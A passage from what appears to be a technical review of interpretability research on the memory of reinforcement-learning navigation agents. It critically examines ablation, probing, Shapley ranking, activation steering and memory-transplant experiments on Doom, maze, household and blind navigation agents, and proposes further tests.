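In one episode that forms part of the evidence, the agent came across the soul-sphere before it had the red armour. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that the network responds to, did not highlight the sphere, and Expert 2 saw no change in the memory. When the agent met the sphere again after collecting the other three items, the map highlighted it and the memory changed. Expert 2 first thought that the agent had failed to perceive the sphere, but he concluded that it had ignored the sphere until it was time to collect it. If the two views were alike, the image layers gave the GRU much the same features both times, so the difference arose in the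 GRU, where a flag for collected items would have to act.

Expert 1 also noticed that the agent entered a dead end and turned right for almost 15 steps until it faced the other way. Later it went back into the same dead end and escaped the same way. He concluded that the agent's memory did not contain the dead end.

If the experts are right, the agent gets by without remembering where items were and going back for them, which is one of the abilities Beeching and colleagues meant the task to test. Their own baseline agent scored 0.861 on unseen mazes with four items, 0.522 with six and 0.083 with eight. Scores would fall roughly like this if an agent had to search afresh for every item and ran out of time, although longer sequences are also harder to learn.

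I am less convinced that the memory holds no locations. A location spread over many elements, each changing slightly, would not be visible on a heat map, so a probe is needed to test this claim. The agent may also have stored the dead end without using it. Expert 2's element is evidence against the strictest version of the conclusion, because it seems to store a fact about an item that the agent has not collected yet. It would help to test whether the agent reaches an item it saw earlier sooner than an unseen item at the same distance, but the paper reports no such comparison.

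Jaunet and colleagues had a different impression of another agent, which has 512 memory elements and plays a Doom scenario about staying alive. The agent had three health packs in view, all within eight steps, but turned away and went to packs that were out of view. They suggest that it was returning to packs it had seen before. They also found two elements in this agent that changed with the direction it turned. One was blue when the agent turned left and orange when it turned right, and the other had the opposite colors.

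These two elements are the study's most direct link to a local decision. Some elements had to follow the turns, though, because the final layer computes the movements from the hidden state and nothing else. Its weights would show exactly how much each one contributes:

log(p_left / p_right) = c + Σᵢ (w_left,ᵢ − w_right,ᵢ) hᵢ

where c is a constant. If the two weights of an element differ by 0.5, a swing from −0.8 to 0.8 adds 0.8 to the left-hand side and multiplies the odds of left over right by about 2.2. If they are equal, the element has no direct effect on the choice between left and right. The paper does not give these weights.

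A third element in that agent dropped when the agent picked up poison and then gradually recovered. Jaunet and colleagues interpret it as the agent's estimate of its own health, which the agent can't observe. Once, the element did not drop when the agent picked up poison. They suggest that the agent had registered the vial as dodged because it was no longer in view. That may be true, but an element that responds to a vial close ahead could behave the same way without tracking health. Because the health interpretation can explain exceptions this easily, it needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

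### Erasing half of the memory

The only experiment in the paper that alters a memory also uses the 512-element agent. The agent loses 8 health points every 8 steps, gains 20 from a health pack, and loses 30 from a vial of poison. It has to survive for 525 steps and doesn't need to remember an order of items. Jaunet and colleagues erased elements by multiplying them by zero before every decision, and averaged the results over 100 episodes.

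| Elements kept | Steps survived | Health packs | Poison vials | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| The 256 most active | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |
| 12 chosen with DRLViz | 462.27 | 34.38 | 4.91 | 78.04 |

Erasing half of the memory reduced the agent's score by 10 steps, or 2 percent. Jaunet and colleagues hypothesize that at least 256 of the elements are not essential. That looks plausible for this score in this scenario, but the ablation erased the elements that were already closest to zero, so it changed the memory about as little as erasing half of it could. In an episode the paper examines earlier, fewer than 50 elements were highly active throughout.

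Erasing a random half of the memory elements would have shown whether the ranking by activity matters, and erasing the active half would have shown whether the agent needs those elements. The table also gives no measure of spread. If the agent died about halfway through each episode it lost, the three averages correspond to roughly 8, 12 and 24 deaths in 100 episodes. The difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance, but the one between 8 and 24 probably is not.

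The 12-element result is more interesting than the halving. An agent that collected nothing would die after about 104 steps, while the agent with 12 elements, 2 percent of its memory, lasted 462. It became hesitant, ran in circles and bumped into walls, but still found most of the health packs. The obvious comparison would have been an agent with 12 randomly chosen elements.

It is also hard to tell how much memory the scenario requires. The hidden state also carries the current image, so erasing elements removes some of what the agent sees as well as what it remembers. The experimenters could separate the two by clearing the old hidden state before each update and leaving the new one intact. The agent would then see normally but remember nothing. If it still survived for about 500 steps, we could learn little about memory from the halving experiment. Jaunet later repeated the comparison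 of full and half memory in his thesis and added that the halved agent's actions look a bit more erratic, which might explain the extra poison. Average scores can therefore stay close even when local decisions get worse.

### Thirty-two elements that readers can erase

*What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) is an interactive article that lets readers try such ablations on an agent with only 32 memory elements. Readers choose a way of erasing elements and see how the agent's path changes on the four-item task. After random erasures, the agent may turn away from an item, go in circles, skip items or succeed. How badly it fails depends on which elements are missing, not on how many.

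When the agent kept only the eight memory elements that changed most, it almost reached the last items before time ran out. With five more elements, added by hand, it finished the episode using 13 of its 32 elements. Jaunet writes in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that he and his colleagues chose those five because their activity suggested a link with the last item, which earlier reduced versions had trouble reaching.

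This comes closer to causal evidence than anything the experts did with DRLViz. It also fits how the ranking works, since a flag that switches once scores low on CHANGE. The top eight would probably leave it out, and adding elements that were active near the end would put it back. But there are 42,504 ways to choose five elements from the remaining 24, and nobody has reported how many of the other combinations would have worked. The result also comes from a single episode, and Jaunet accepts in his thesis that it needs checking on many episodes and harder situations.

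### Hypotheses, and a test for one flag

Jaunet and colleagues conclude that analysts using DRLViz "were able to explain parts of the memory", in particular local decisions and higher-level strategies. They also write that the experts formed hypotheses about the memory. The evidence supports this second, much weaker claim, because every flag was inferred from an element that varied with an event in recorded play. Jaunet's thesis repeats the stronger claim, but it also calls the experts' results "hints" for hypotheses to study outside DRLViz, for example with statistics.

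The pair of elements that Expert 1 linked to the health pack would be a good place to start. The first experiment only requires changing the game, not the memory. The experimenter deletes the pack after the two elements switch on but before the agent touches it. If the elements stay on and the agent leaves to look for the soul-sphere, they cannot be a record that the agent collected the pack.

If they pass, the next step is to set them directly:

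1. On new episodes, measure the usual values of both elements before and after the agent collects the health pack.
2. Find moments when the agent has both armours and can see both the health pack and the soul-sphere. Write the "after" values into the memory once, before the next GRU update, and let the agent continue. It should pass the pack and take the sphere, which ends the episode.
3. After the agent has really collected the pack, write the "before" values. It should now ignore the sphere and search for a pack that no longer exists.
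4. Repeat this with each element alone, in case either is enough.
5. Repeat it with 99 other pairs chosen at random, as a control.

The timing in step 2 matters because values written after the update, just before the final layer, may do nothing. That layer cannot combine them with what the agent sees. A specific effect would show that the two elements control part of the agent's strategy, namely which item it seeks next, but it would not show how the agent chooses a route. Failing to find a specific effect would be harder to interpret, since the GRU might overwrite the new values at once or store the same information elsewhere.

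No one appears to have published this test on the Doom agent. The script that Jaunet and colleagues released with DRLViz lets users erase memory elements by choosing a ranking and how many elements to keep, but it doesn't let them set an element to a chosen value. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a later tool for agents that play Atari games. This tool also ranks memory elements to find interpretable ones, but its users perturb the agent's inputs rather than its memory.

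*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports the most similar later experiment, on different agents. These agents normally took about 250 steps to settle into a solution, but only about 50 when the researchers started an episode with a hidden state taken from an agent that had already settled. The figure stayed at about 50 when they kept only the directions in the hidden state that ranked highest in a correlation analysis and randomised everything else, while a negative control left the agent with what the paper calls "amnesia". This is good evidence that those directions carry what the agent has learned during an episode, but it does not show that any single element works as a flag.

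## Units that track a visible target in household and maze agents

Experts found the Doom agent's item flags by looking at a heat map with 128 rows. In 2022, Kshitij Dwivedi and colleagues introduced a statistical alternative, the Interpretability System for Embodied Agents (iSEE). They used it on agents that navigate simulated homes and whose memory is a GRU with 512 elements. Some agents do object search, finding a type of object such as a television, and others do coordinate search, reaching a point whose position they receive as numbers.

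### How iSEE ranks memory elements

Dwivedi and colleagues recorded the agents' memories on routes steered by people. Each network updated its hidden state from a route's images but did not control the camera, so every network, including an untrained one, received the same images.

The drawback of using a person's route is that it may put the agent's memory into states the agent rarely reaches on its own. People also tend to head for the target, so the target usually comes into view late in the episode, when any element that drifts upward over time will also be high.

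At every step, the simulator provides facts such as whether the target is visible, which nearby places the agent could reach, and how far it has come from its starting point. For each fact, iSEE trains a probe made of boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether element 10 is above 0.3, and then gives an estimate. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The combined trees can capture thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum would miss.

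A forest of small trees over 512 elements is hard to interpret, so iSEE uses Shapley values to divide the credit for the probe's estimates among the elements. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among its players.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the value of element i among n elements as

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here S runs over every group of elements that leaves out i, V(S) is what that group achieves together, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. The formula averages how much i adds to each group, giving every group size equal weight.

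Suppose a probe uses only two elements, A and B, and estimates how likely it is that a television is in view:

| Elements whose values the probe has | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 |

A adds 0.5 on its own and 0.2 when B is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. B adds 0.4 on its own and 0.1 when A is already present, so its value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.6, which is the total rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Elements are then ranked by the average size of their Shapley values over many moments.

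### What the ranking found

Dwivedi and colleagues found information about the target in about 50 of the 512 elements for object search and in only 5 for coordinate search. They linked element 10 to whether the target is visible. The difference between 50 and 5 makes sense because an object-search agent has to recognise many kinds of object from many angles, while a coordinate-search agent gets its target as a few numbers.

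Both counts describe only what the probe uses, though, and the memory may hold the same information elsewhere. If element B were an exact copy of element A, a tree could split on either one. If training always chose A, B would have a Shapley value of zero despite holding the same information. So the 5 elements may have been enough for the trees without being the only ones that hold the information.

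The untrained agents are the baseline, so the evidence for learning is how much better a probe predicts the target's visibility from the trained agent's memory than from theirs on the same routes. Raw accuracy can be misleading because, if the target is in view on 10 percent of steps, a probe that always predicts "not visible" is right 90 percent of the time.

Even a large margin would not show whether the agent uses element 10. Two other methods apply the same formula to a different payoff. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), a paper on choosing which units to preserve when a network learns new tasks, sets V(S) to the network's own performance. An element that tracks visibility perfectly but has no influence on later layers or later steps would score zero under that payoff, though it could rank first under iSEE's.

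The performance payoff also handles redundancy. When either of two elements can produce a behaviour on its own, single ablations give both a score of zero, but the Shapley formula gives each of them one half. With 512 elements, the exact formula is impractical to compute because it covers 2⁵¹¹ groups for each element. An analyst has to sample groups instead, and each sample requires running the agent through many episodes.

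### Critical elements and a removable tenth

Dwivedi and colleagues masked elements in the agents and report two results that seem to conflict. Masking critical individual elements had a dramatic effect on behaviour, yet removing 10 percent of the elements did not hurt performance.

The severity of the test depends largely on which 10 percent of the elements are removed. A tenth of 512 is 51, about the number that carry target information in object search. Removing exactly those would be a severe test, but removing a random 51 would take out only about five of them and leave the other 45 or so in place.

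Random removal is also likely to miss a critical element. It leaves any given element in place 90 percent of the time, and all of a given five 59 percent of the time. Suppose removing one element cuts an agent's success rate from 80 to 20 percent, and no other element affects it. Removing 51 elements at random would include that element in one draw out of ten, so the average over many draws would fall by 6 points, and a single draw would most likely show no fall at all. Removing the lowest-ranked elements instead would leave the critical one in place by design.

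The two results also concern different things, since an agent can behave very differently and still succeed. It might circle a room twice before approaching the television, or turn away and come back. Similarly, the Doom agent survived about as long without half of its memory, although its movements became more erratic.

The results are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that a few elements of the memory matter a great deal and many matter little, but they don't support the claim that the agent needs only a few elements. Running the same episodes under four masking conditions (the top element, the top 51, a random 51 and the bottom 51) and recording both success and the agent's path would settle most of this question.

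The most informative experiment on element 10 would be to set its value directly. An analyst could set it to its usual "visible" value in a room with no television, and to its usual "not visible" value when a television is in plain view. If the element controls the local decision, the agent should approach or stop as if a television were there in the first case, and walk past the television in the second.

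### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind on a simpler agent, a network that moves a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

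Mini and colleagues studied the fork, the square where the two routes split. Across about 5,000 mazes with a fork, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. An ideal route planner would ignore straight-line distance, since walls can mean a long route to a nearby square. The mouse seems to decide locally, favoring cheese that looks close.

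One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. The network computes these numbers afresh from each image and then discards them, so the channels are not memory. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive numbers appear where the cheese is.

To test whether the cheese's location is what these channels pass on, they replaced the values of all 11 with values from a different maze. The replacement should do nothing if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the mouse act as though the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the fork changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 percent when it was elsewhere.

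A second measure, the average change in action probabilities over every open square, is less flattering:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the first row depends on where the cheese is, as the hypothesis requires. But 0.88 is 70 percent of 1.26, so most of the disturbance occurs even when the new values match the cheese's actual location. Either the 11 channels must carry other information that the network uses, or the mismatch between the new values and the rest of the maze must disrupt the network. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They suggest that the channels they picked may be unusually influential, and that the average does not show whether the changes are concentrated on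 a few pivotal squares. The second point is a good one because most squares in a corridor offer only one sensible move.

### One number that redirects the mouse

In the more striking experiment, Mini and colleagues set one position in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponds to that position. The mouse is unlikely to do this by accident, because the analyst chooses the location in advance.

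To measure success, they removed the cheese and aimed the mouse at every square in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the shortest path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average per-move probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695, with a smaller push of +1.0 in each. These averages are for single moves, not the share of attempts that reached the target. At 0.647 per move, the chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move is about 1.3 percent, and at 0.695 it is 2.6 percent. The arrival rate would be higher, because a mouse that hesitates or bumps into a wall may still reach the target.

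The score falls steeply for squares farther from the route to the top right, which the mouse favours even without an edit. On a web page about the paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that with seven channels edited, the score is about 0.9 for squares on that route, drops below 0.3 by a distance of 25 steps, and stays near 0.2 out to 50. The mouse has five actions, so choosing at random would score exactly 0.2. At long range, the edited mouse therefore does about as well as chance. It still does better than the unedited mouse, which goes elsewhere. The ratio of the edited mouse's score to the unedited mouse's peaks at about 5 near the favoured route and stays above 1 at every distance. Success also falls as mazes get larger.

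Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also has mechanisms for seeking cheese outside the 11 channels. This fits an ablation in their first account of the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, posted online earlier in 2023. Setting all of channel 55 to zero weakened the pull of the cheese reliably but only slightly. So the mouse hardly needs channel 55 to find cheese, even though changing one number in it can be enough to redirect the mouse.

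The same account shows that tracking the cheese is a poor guide to what a channel does. Channels 42, 55 and 88 all track it, so an analyst with only the recordings would have given them the same label. Editing channel 88 steered the mouse much as editing channel 55 did, but editing channel 42 had a very different effect that seemed confined to certain parts of the maze.

### Seeing the cheese or wanting it

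A reader of that first account asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode the cheese's location. Turner replied that motivation must ultimately be built from simpler computations, so changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would be one way of changing its cheese-seeking motivation.

It is worth distinguishing a unit that records the cheese's position from one that drives the mouse toward a position. Moving either signal would redirect the mouse, but changing its strength without moving it would have different effects in the two cases. A result from Mini and colleagues bears on this. They subtracted the layer's values for a maze without cheese from its values for the same maze with cheese, which gives a direction across all 32,768 numbers. Subtracting this "cheese vector" as the mouse moved made it far less likely to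 turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

That asymmetry fits a signal for the cheese's location better than one for the mouse's desire to reach it. Repeating the location adds no information, whereas strengthening the desire should have drawn the mouse more strongly to the cheese. The vector also worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. As a control, the team added random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse move incoherently and did not selectively stop it from seeking the cheese.

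What the channels recognise as cheese is a separate question. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects that they had not met in training. Shape usually guided the agents' choices more than colour, and a preference from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. The study covers only behaviour, but it suggests a check for any target-tracking unit. A unit that follows a red cross may respond to crosses in general, and testing it with a blue cross and a red ring would help show whether it does.

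### What a network without memory can and cannot show

The maze network has no hidden state. It chooses each move using only the current image, which shows the entire maze. Its channels therefore can't hold the cheese's position after the cheese disappears, and the +5.5 edit works only because the researchers apply it at every step. If they applied it once, it could change only one move. The next image would produce normal values in channel 55, and the mouse would move as usual from its new position.

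The experiment shows that, in at least one trained agent, a small, identifiable part of the network carries the location of a visible target, and that editing this part changes local decisions in the direction the analyst predicted. When the agent walks a long way to the edited spot, it makes each of these decisions afresh from the current image and the same edit. The experiment does not show whether a recurrent agent stores a target's location in one element, in many, or at all.

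Element 10 of the household agents' memory may reflect only the current image and retain nothing about the television once it leaves the frame. An analyst could test this by showing the agent the television, turning the camera away, and comparing its memory with that of an agent that received the same later images but never saw the television. If an element still differs after 20 steps, and swapping its value between the two runs changes which way the agent turns, that element stores the target and contributes to the decision.

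Channels have another advantage over GRU elements in experiments like these. Each position in channel 55 corresponds to a place in the maze, so the analyst knows which number to change to send the mouse to a chosen square. Element 10 is a single number with no such layout. Its value might indicate that a television is visible, but it is unlikely to encode what the object is, where it is and how far away it is all at once.

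### Later work on navigation agents

Editing a position represented inside a network does not always change the agent's action. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-OSS-20B acts in a grid. The researchers moved either the agent or the goal so that the best action changed, recorded the model's internal values, and copied them into the original run one layer at a time. The model's action never changed in 456 runs.

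A likely reason is that the original positions were still available to the model elsewhere, so changing one layer left plenty of evidence for the old answer. The researchers also ran 144 cases in which the action should have stayed the same, and it did. That rules out gross damage to the model, but a patch with no effect would also pass this test. The result shows only that none of these single-layer replacements controls the model's choice, not that the model ignores positions. The paper calls for further work to isolate an intervention that does control the choice.

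*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) examines steering an agent's choice between two routes to the same goal, which is harder than steering it toward a place. The gridworld agent learns only to reach the goal, and the researchers then try to add a route preference by shifting the values in its hidden layers. This agent has no memory either, so the shift must stay in place throughout the episode for the preference to last. A steered agent that kept to one route would appear to follow a consistent strategy without storing it.

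Work on household-style navigation has moved to real robots. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a robot over 262 episodes in a real building. The robot does coordinate search with a two-layer GRU, and its best version reached the goal in 92.5 percent of real trials. Probes of the agent's memory recovered some of the scene's layout and the explored area, as well as fairly precise plans over a short horizon.

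The robot receives the goal's position relative to its starting point and has to work out where the goal lies relative to itself as it moves. To help with this, Janny and colleagues trained an extra output to predict the goal's current relative position as a weighted sum of the hidden state. This directly trained the memory to represent the target in a form that a simple probe can read. If a search for target units found this representation, it would confirm that the extra training worked, but it would be much weaker evidence that reward alone leads agents to develop one.

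The robot's action scores are also weighted sums of the hidden state, so an analyst could compare the two sets of weights. The amount of overlap would show how much the direction that encodes the goal's bearing directly affects the choice to turn. If there were no overlap, the goal could still affect later actions through the GRU's next updates, as a flag for a collected item would have to do in the Doom agent.

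*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) extends causal tests to robots that follow written instructions, using models built on vision-language networks. The researchers vary the images, instructions and memory separately to measure how much each influences the robot's actions. They also steer a real robot by changing its internal values without retraining, to help it recover from mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings.

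## Agents without sight that build a map in memory

A memory element that tracks a television in view may reflect only the current image. Wijmans and colleagues avoided this problem in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) by training agents that receive no images. At each step, the agent receives the goal's position relative to its starting point, its own position and heading relative to that point, its previous action and, in the last half metre, its distance from the goal. None of this describes the building, so in an unfamiliar house the agent can learn about the walls only by remembering where it has moved and where it has got stuck, helped by what it learned about houses in general during training.

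The agent can step forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal. Its network is a three-layer LSTM. Each layer has a hidden state and a cell state of 512 numbers each, so the memory has 3,072 elements. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agents for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings and tested them on 1,008 routes in 18 others. The training reward depended on how much closer each step brought the agent to the goal along the shortest walkable path, so it reflected where the walls were. However, the agent never received a floor plan and got no reward during testing.

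### How well the agents navigate, and how far back they remember

The agents reached the goal on 95.1 percent of routes. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency with SPL, or success weighted by path length, which for one route is

SPL = S × d / max(d, l)

Here S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, d is the length of the shortest path, and l is the distance the agent travelled. The average was 62.9 percent. Dividing this by the success rate gives an average of 66 percent for the successful trips, so those paths were roughly one and a half times as long as the shortest path.

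Agents without memory almost never succeeded, but that alone is weak evidence that agents with memory build a map. A memoryless agent can't even detect that it has hit a wall, because it receives its last attempted action and its current position but not its previous position.

When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agent's memory to its most recent steps, longer histories improved performance up to about 1,000 steps. Many of those steps are turns, since turning 90 degrees takes nine. On the detours they measured, agents covered an average of 8.23 metres in 101 steps. At that rate, they would travel about 80 metres in 1,000 steps.

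The figure of 1,000 is only approximate, because cutting off the history makes the agent's situation look like a trip that began somewhere else, and the agent might have acted differently if it had really started there. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge this and trained other agents with histories of fixed length from the start. These agents did better than the original agent with an equally short history, and they too generally improved with longer histories, but training took so much computation that this check stopped at 256 steps.

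In unfamiliar buildings, the agents tend to follow walls. An agent trained in a single building, with coordinates that stayed the same from trip to trip, took nearly the shortest paths, with an SPL of 99 percent. It could learn that building's layout into its weights, so a good route there is not evidence of memory. All the experiments below use buildings that the agents had never entered.

### Ten elements that signal a collision

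Wijmans and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate from the agent's memory whether its last action ended in a collision. The classifier takes a weighted sum of all 3,072 elements, and it was right 98 percent of the time. They then retrained it with a range of penalties on the size of its weights, which push most of the weights to zero. For each version, they ranked the elements by weight and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 99 percent of its performance. Ten elements, or 0.3 percent of the memory, were enough for 96 percent accuracy. They call these "collision-detection neurons".

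The penalty favours short lists, though, so it could miss copies of the signal elsewhere in the memory. The ranking of target elements in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) could also miss such copies. Deleting the ten elements and training a new classifier on the other 3,062 would show whether the signal is confined to those ten.

An analyst could test whether the ten elements also drive a local decision by setting them to their usual "collision" values while the agent walks down a clear corridor. If the elements do drive the decision, the agent should turn aside as though it had hit a wall.

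### Giving one agent's memory to another

In the study's central experiment, the original agent starts at a point S with an empty memory and finds its way to the goal, T. The researchers then place a second agent, the recipient, at S, copy the original agent's entire final memory into it, and send it to T. The recipient has the same design and sensors as the original agent but its own weights, which it learned by navigating with transplanted memories in the training buildings. Nothing the recipient does affects what the original agent stores.

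Two control groups of recipients made the same trip. One started with an empty memory, and the other started with the memory of an agent that had random weights and that the researchers had led along the original agent's path.

| Agent and starting memory | SPL | Detour removal (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, empty memory | 62.9% | – |
| Recipient, empty memory | about 72% | 0.21 |
| Recipient, memory of the untrained agent | about 72% | 0.23 |
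| Recipient, memory of the trained agent | 85.0% | 0.52 |

The last column compares the two agents' paths. It is the average distance from points on the original path to the nearest point on the recipient's path, minus the same average measured in the other direction. A loop that the recipient skips raises the first average but not the second. Detours were common, and the researchers found at least one in 62 percent of the 216 trips they labelled by hand.

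Wijmans and colleagues emphasise the rise from 62.9 to 85.0 percent, but the recipient gains about 9 of those 22 points even when it starts with an empty memory. Some of this gain comes from leaving out trips on which the original agent failed, an exclusion that would raise the original agent's own score to about 66. The recipient also starts out facing the way the original agent faced when it finished, which might give it information about how that agent approached the goal. The 13-point lead over the controls is the fair measure of what the memory contributes. That is still a large effect, and it depends on what the original agent learned to store, because the untrained agent's memory was no better than an empty one.

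Other results also suggest that the memory holds more than a list of moves to repeat. Replaying the moves would have reproduced the detours. The transplanted memory also helped just as much, within the margin of error, when the recipient had to travel back from T to S. Even without position and heading readings, specially trained recipients often completed trips of up to 5 metres with only the transplanted memory and the previous action as inputs.

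The evidence for shortcuts through unvisited space is less striking. On trips where the original agent had been inefficient, the recipient's distance from the nearest point of the original path averaged 0.32 metres on the way to T and 0.55 metres on the way back. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about places the agent never entered, such as the middle of a room whose edges it followed. That is plausible, but 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, and the average could be the same whether the recipient cut corners slightly on every trip or took large shortcuts on a few.

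### Why the transplant does not identify the elements

The recipient gets all 3,072 values at once. Its better routes show that the values together contain useful information about the building, but not which values hold it, and the useful part could be very small. Suppose the shortest route is 12 metres and begins with a left turn. The original agent turns right, walks 4 metres into a dead end, comes back, and then takes the shortest route, for a total of 20 metres and an SPL of 60 percent. A recipient can score 100 percent if all it gets from the memory is that it should turn left, and a single element could hold that yes-or-no fact.

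A partial transplant would narrow this down. The experimenter would copy only some elements and fill the rest with values from another building. Each selection would need its own trained recipient, because a recipient that has learned to use complete memories may fail with a mixture. The ten collision elements alone should help little, because they describe only the last move. To build a map, the network must combine each collision with the agent's position at the time and store the result somewhere that the next few moves don't overwrite. If the network uses the ten elements to do this, holding them at "no collision" throughout the original trip should make the final memory less useful.

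It is also unclear whether the original agent can use what it has stored. The recipient is trained separately, so its navigation, much like a probe's output, shows what information the memory contains but not whether the original agent can use it. A more direct test would return the original agent to S with its memory intact. Similarly, the maze agents in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) keep their hidden state between attempts and then take shorter routes.

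The result is also limited because the transplant used only S and T as destinations. Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals*, argue that finding a spatial representation does not reveal which computation uses it. They recommend identifying the computation by testing navigators with new starting points, new goals and changed surroundings. Sending the recipient to a third place that the original agent had passed, or closing a door on the old route when the agent had already found another, would better distinguish a map from a path with its detours removed. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" broadly, for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they accept that their results do not meet stricter definitions of a cognitive map.

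### Decoding the floor plan, and the missing detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the original agent's final memory by marking each square of a 96 × 96 grid as walkable or not. They scored the plan only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two maps share divided by the area that either covers. The average IoU was 32.5 percent for plans drawn from the trained agent's memory and 12.5 percent for those drawn from the untrained agent's.

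Some of the drawing comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall opposite, as in a corridor. The comparison with an untrained agent controls for this because that agent's decoder learned from the same buildings. The 20-point difference therefore reflects what the trained agent's memory added.

Other decoders estimated where the agent had been. Their average error for its position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory from an unrelated trip. The estimates were worse for positions on detours, and Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets these loops and keeps what matters for the task. Part of the difference may come from their error measure, which divides the error by the distance between the past and present positions. An error of half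 a metre counts as 50 percent at a distance of 1 metre but 10 percent at 5 metres, and an agent that has walked in a loop is often close to where it was. The error measure can't explain why a separate decoder, which drew all visited places on a map, was also less confident about a detour in the example they show.

Predictions of the agent's future position were better than chance 10 steps ahead, but further ahead their error in metres was no better than chance. They were badly wrong when the agent was about to turn back, which makes sense because an agent that expected a dead end would not have walked into it. The memory seems to contain much better information about the explored part of the building than about the route ahead.

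The two searches were too different to show that the network stores collisions in a few elements and the map as a distributed code. The researchers looked for collisions, a single yes-or-no fact, with a weighted sum and deliberately shortened the list of elements. The map consisted of thousands of facts, and they searched for it with a many-layered network that always received the whole vector. Ten elements are probably too few to hold a floor plan, but a few hundred might be enough. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how the network stores its map. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) gives some support for a distributed code in a different LSTM agent, whose units, unlike "place cells" in animal brains, did not respond to one compact area each.

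### Do agents with sight build maps?

The evidence from agents that can see is mixed. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with an agent that had a depth camera. The untrained memory scored slightly higher than the trained memory on IoU (42.9 percent against 40.1), but the trained memory scored higher on a measure that gives walkable and blocked squares equal weight (61.8 percent against 53.1). They could not repeat the transplant because sighted agents already take nearly the best route on the first trip. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution.

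Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning with a MOLE* that training gives a sighted agent little reason to remember visible obstacles, because it can avoid them by reacting to the current image. They therefore passed a sighted agent's memory to a blind helper that had to reach points 3 to 5 metres away, and used the helper's mistakes to improve what the sighted agent stored. On a real robot, the resulting agent succeeded in 9 of 11 trials, compared with 5 for an agent trained by reward alone and 8 for one that imitated shortest paths.

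Their probes also show that a more accurate map is not necessarily more useful for planning routes. The map decoded from the reward-trained agent had an IoU of 31.0 percent, and a route planner using it succeeded for 37.9 percent of test points. The map decoded from the helper-trained memory had an IoU of 19.8 percent, but the planner succeeded for 66.5 percent. Wrongly marking a doorway as blocked changes only a few squares of the map, but it can cut off an entire room. The blind agents' IoU of 32.5 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well a planner could use their maps.

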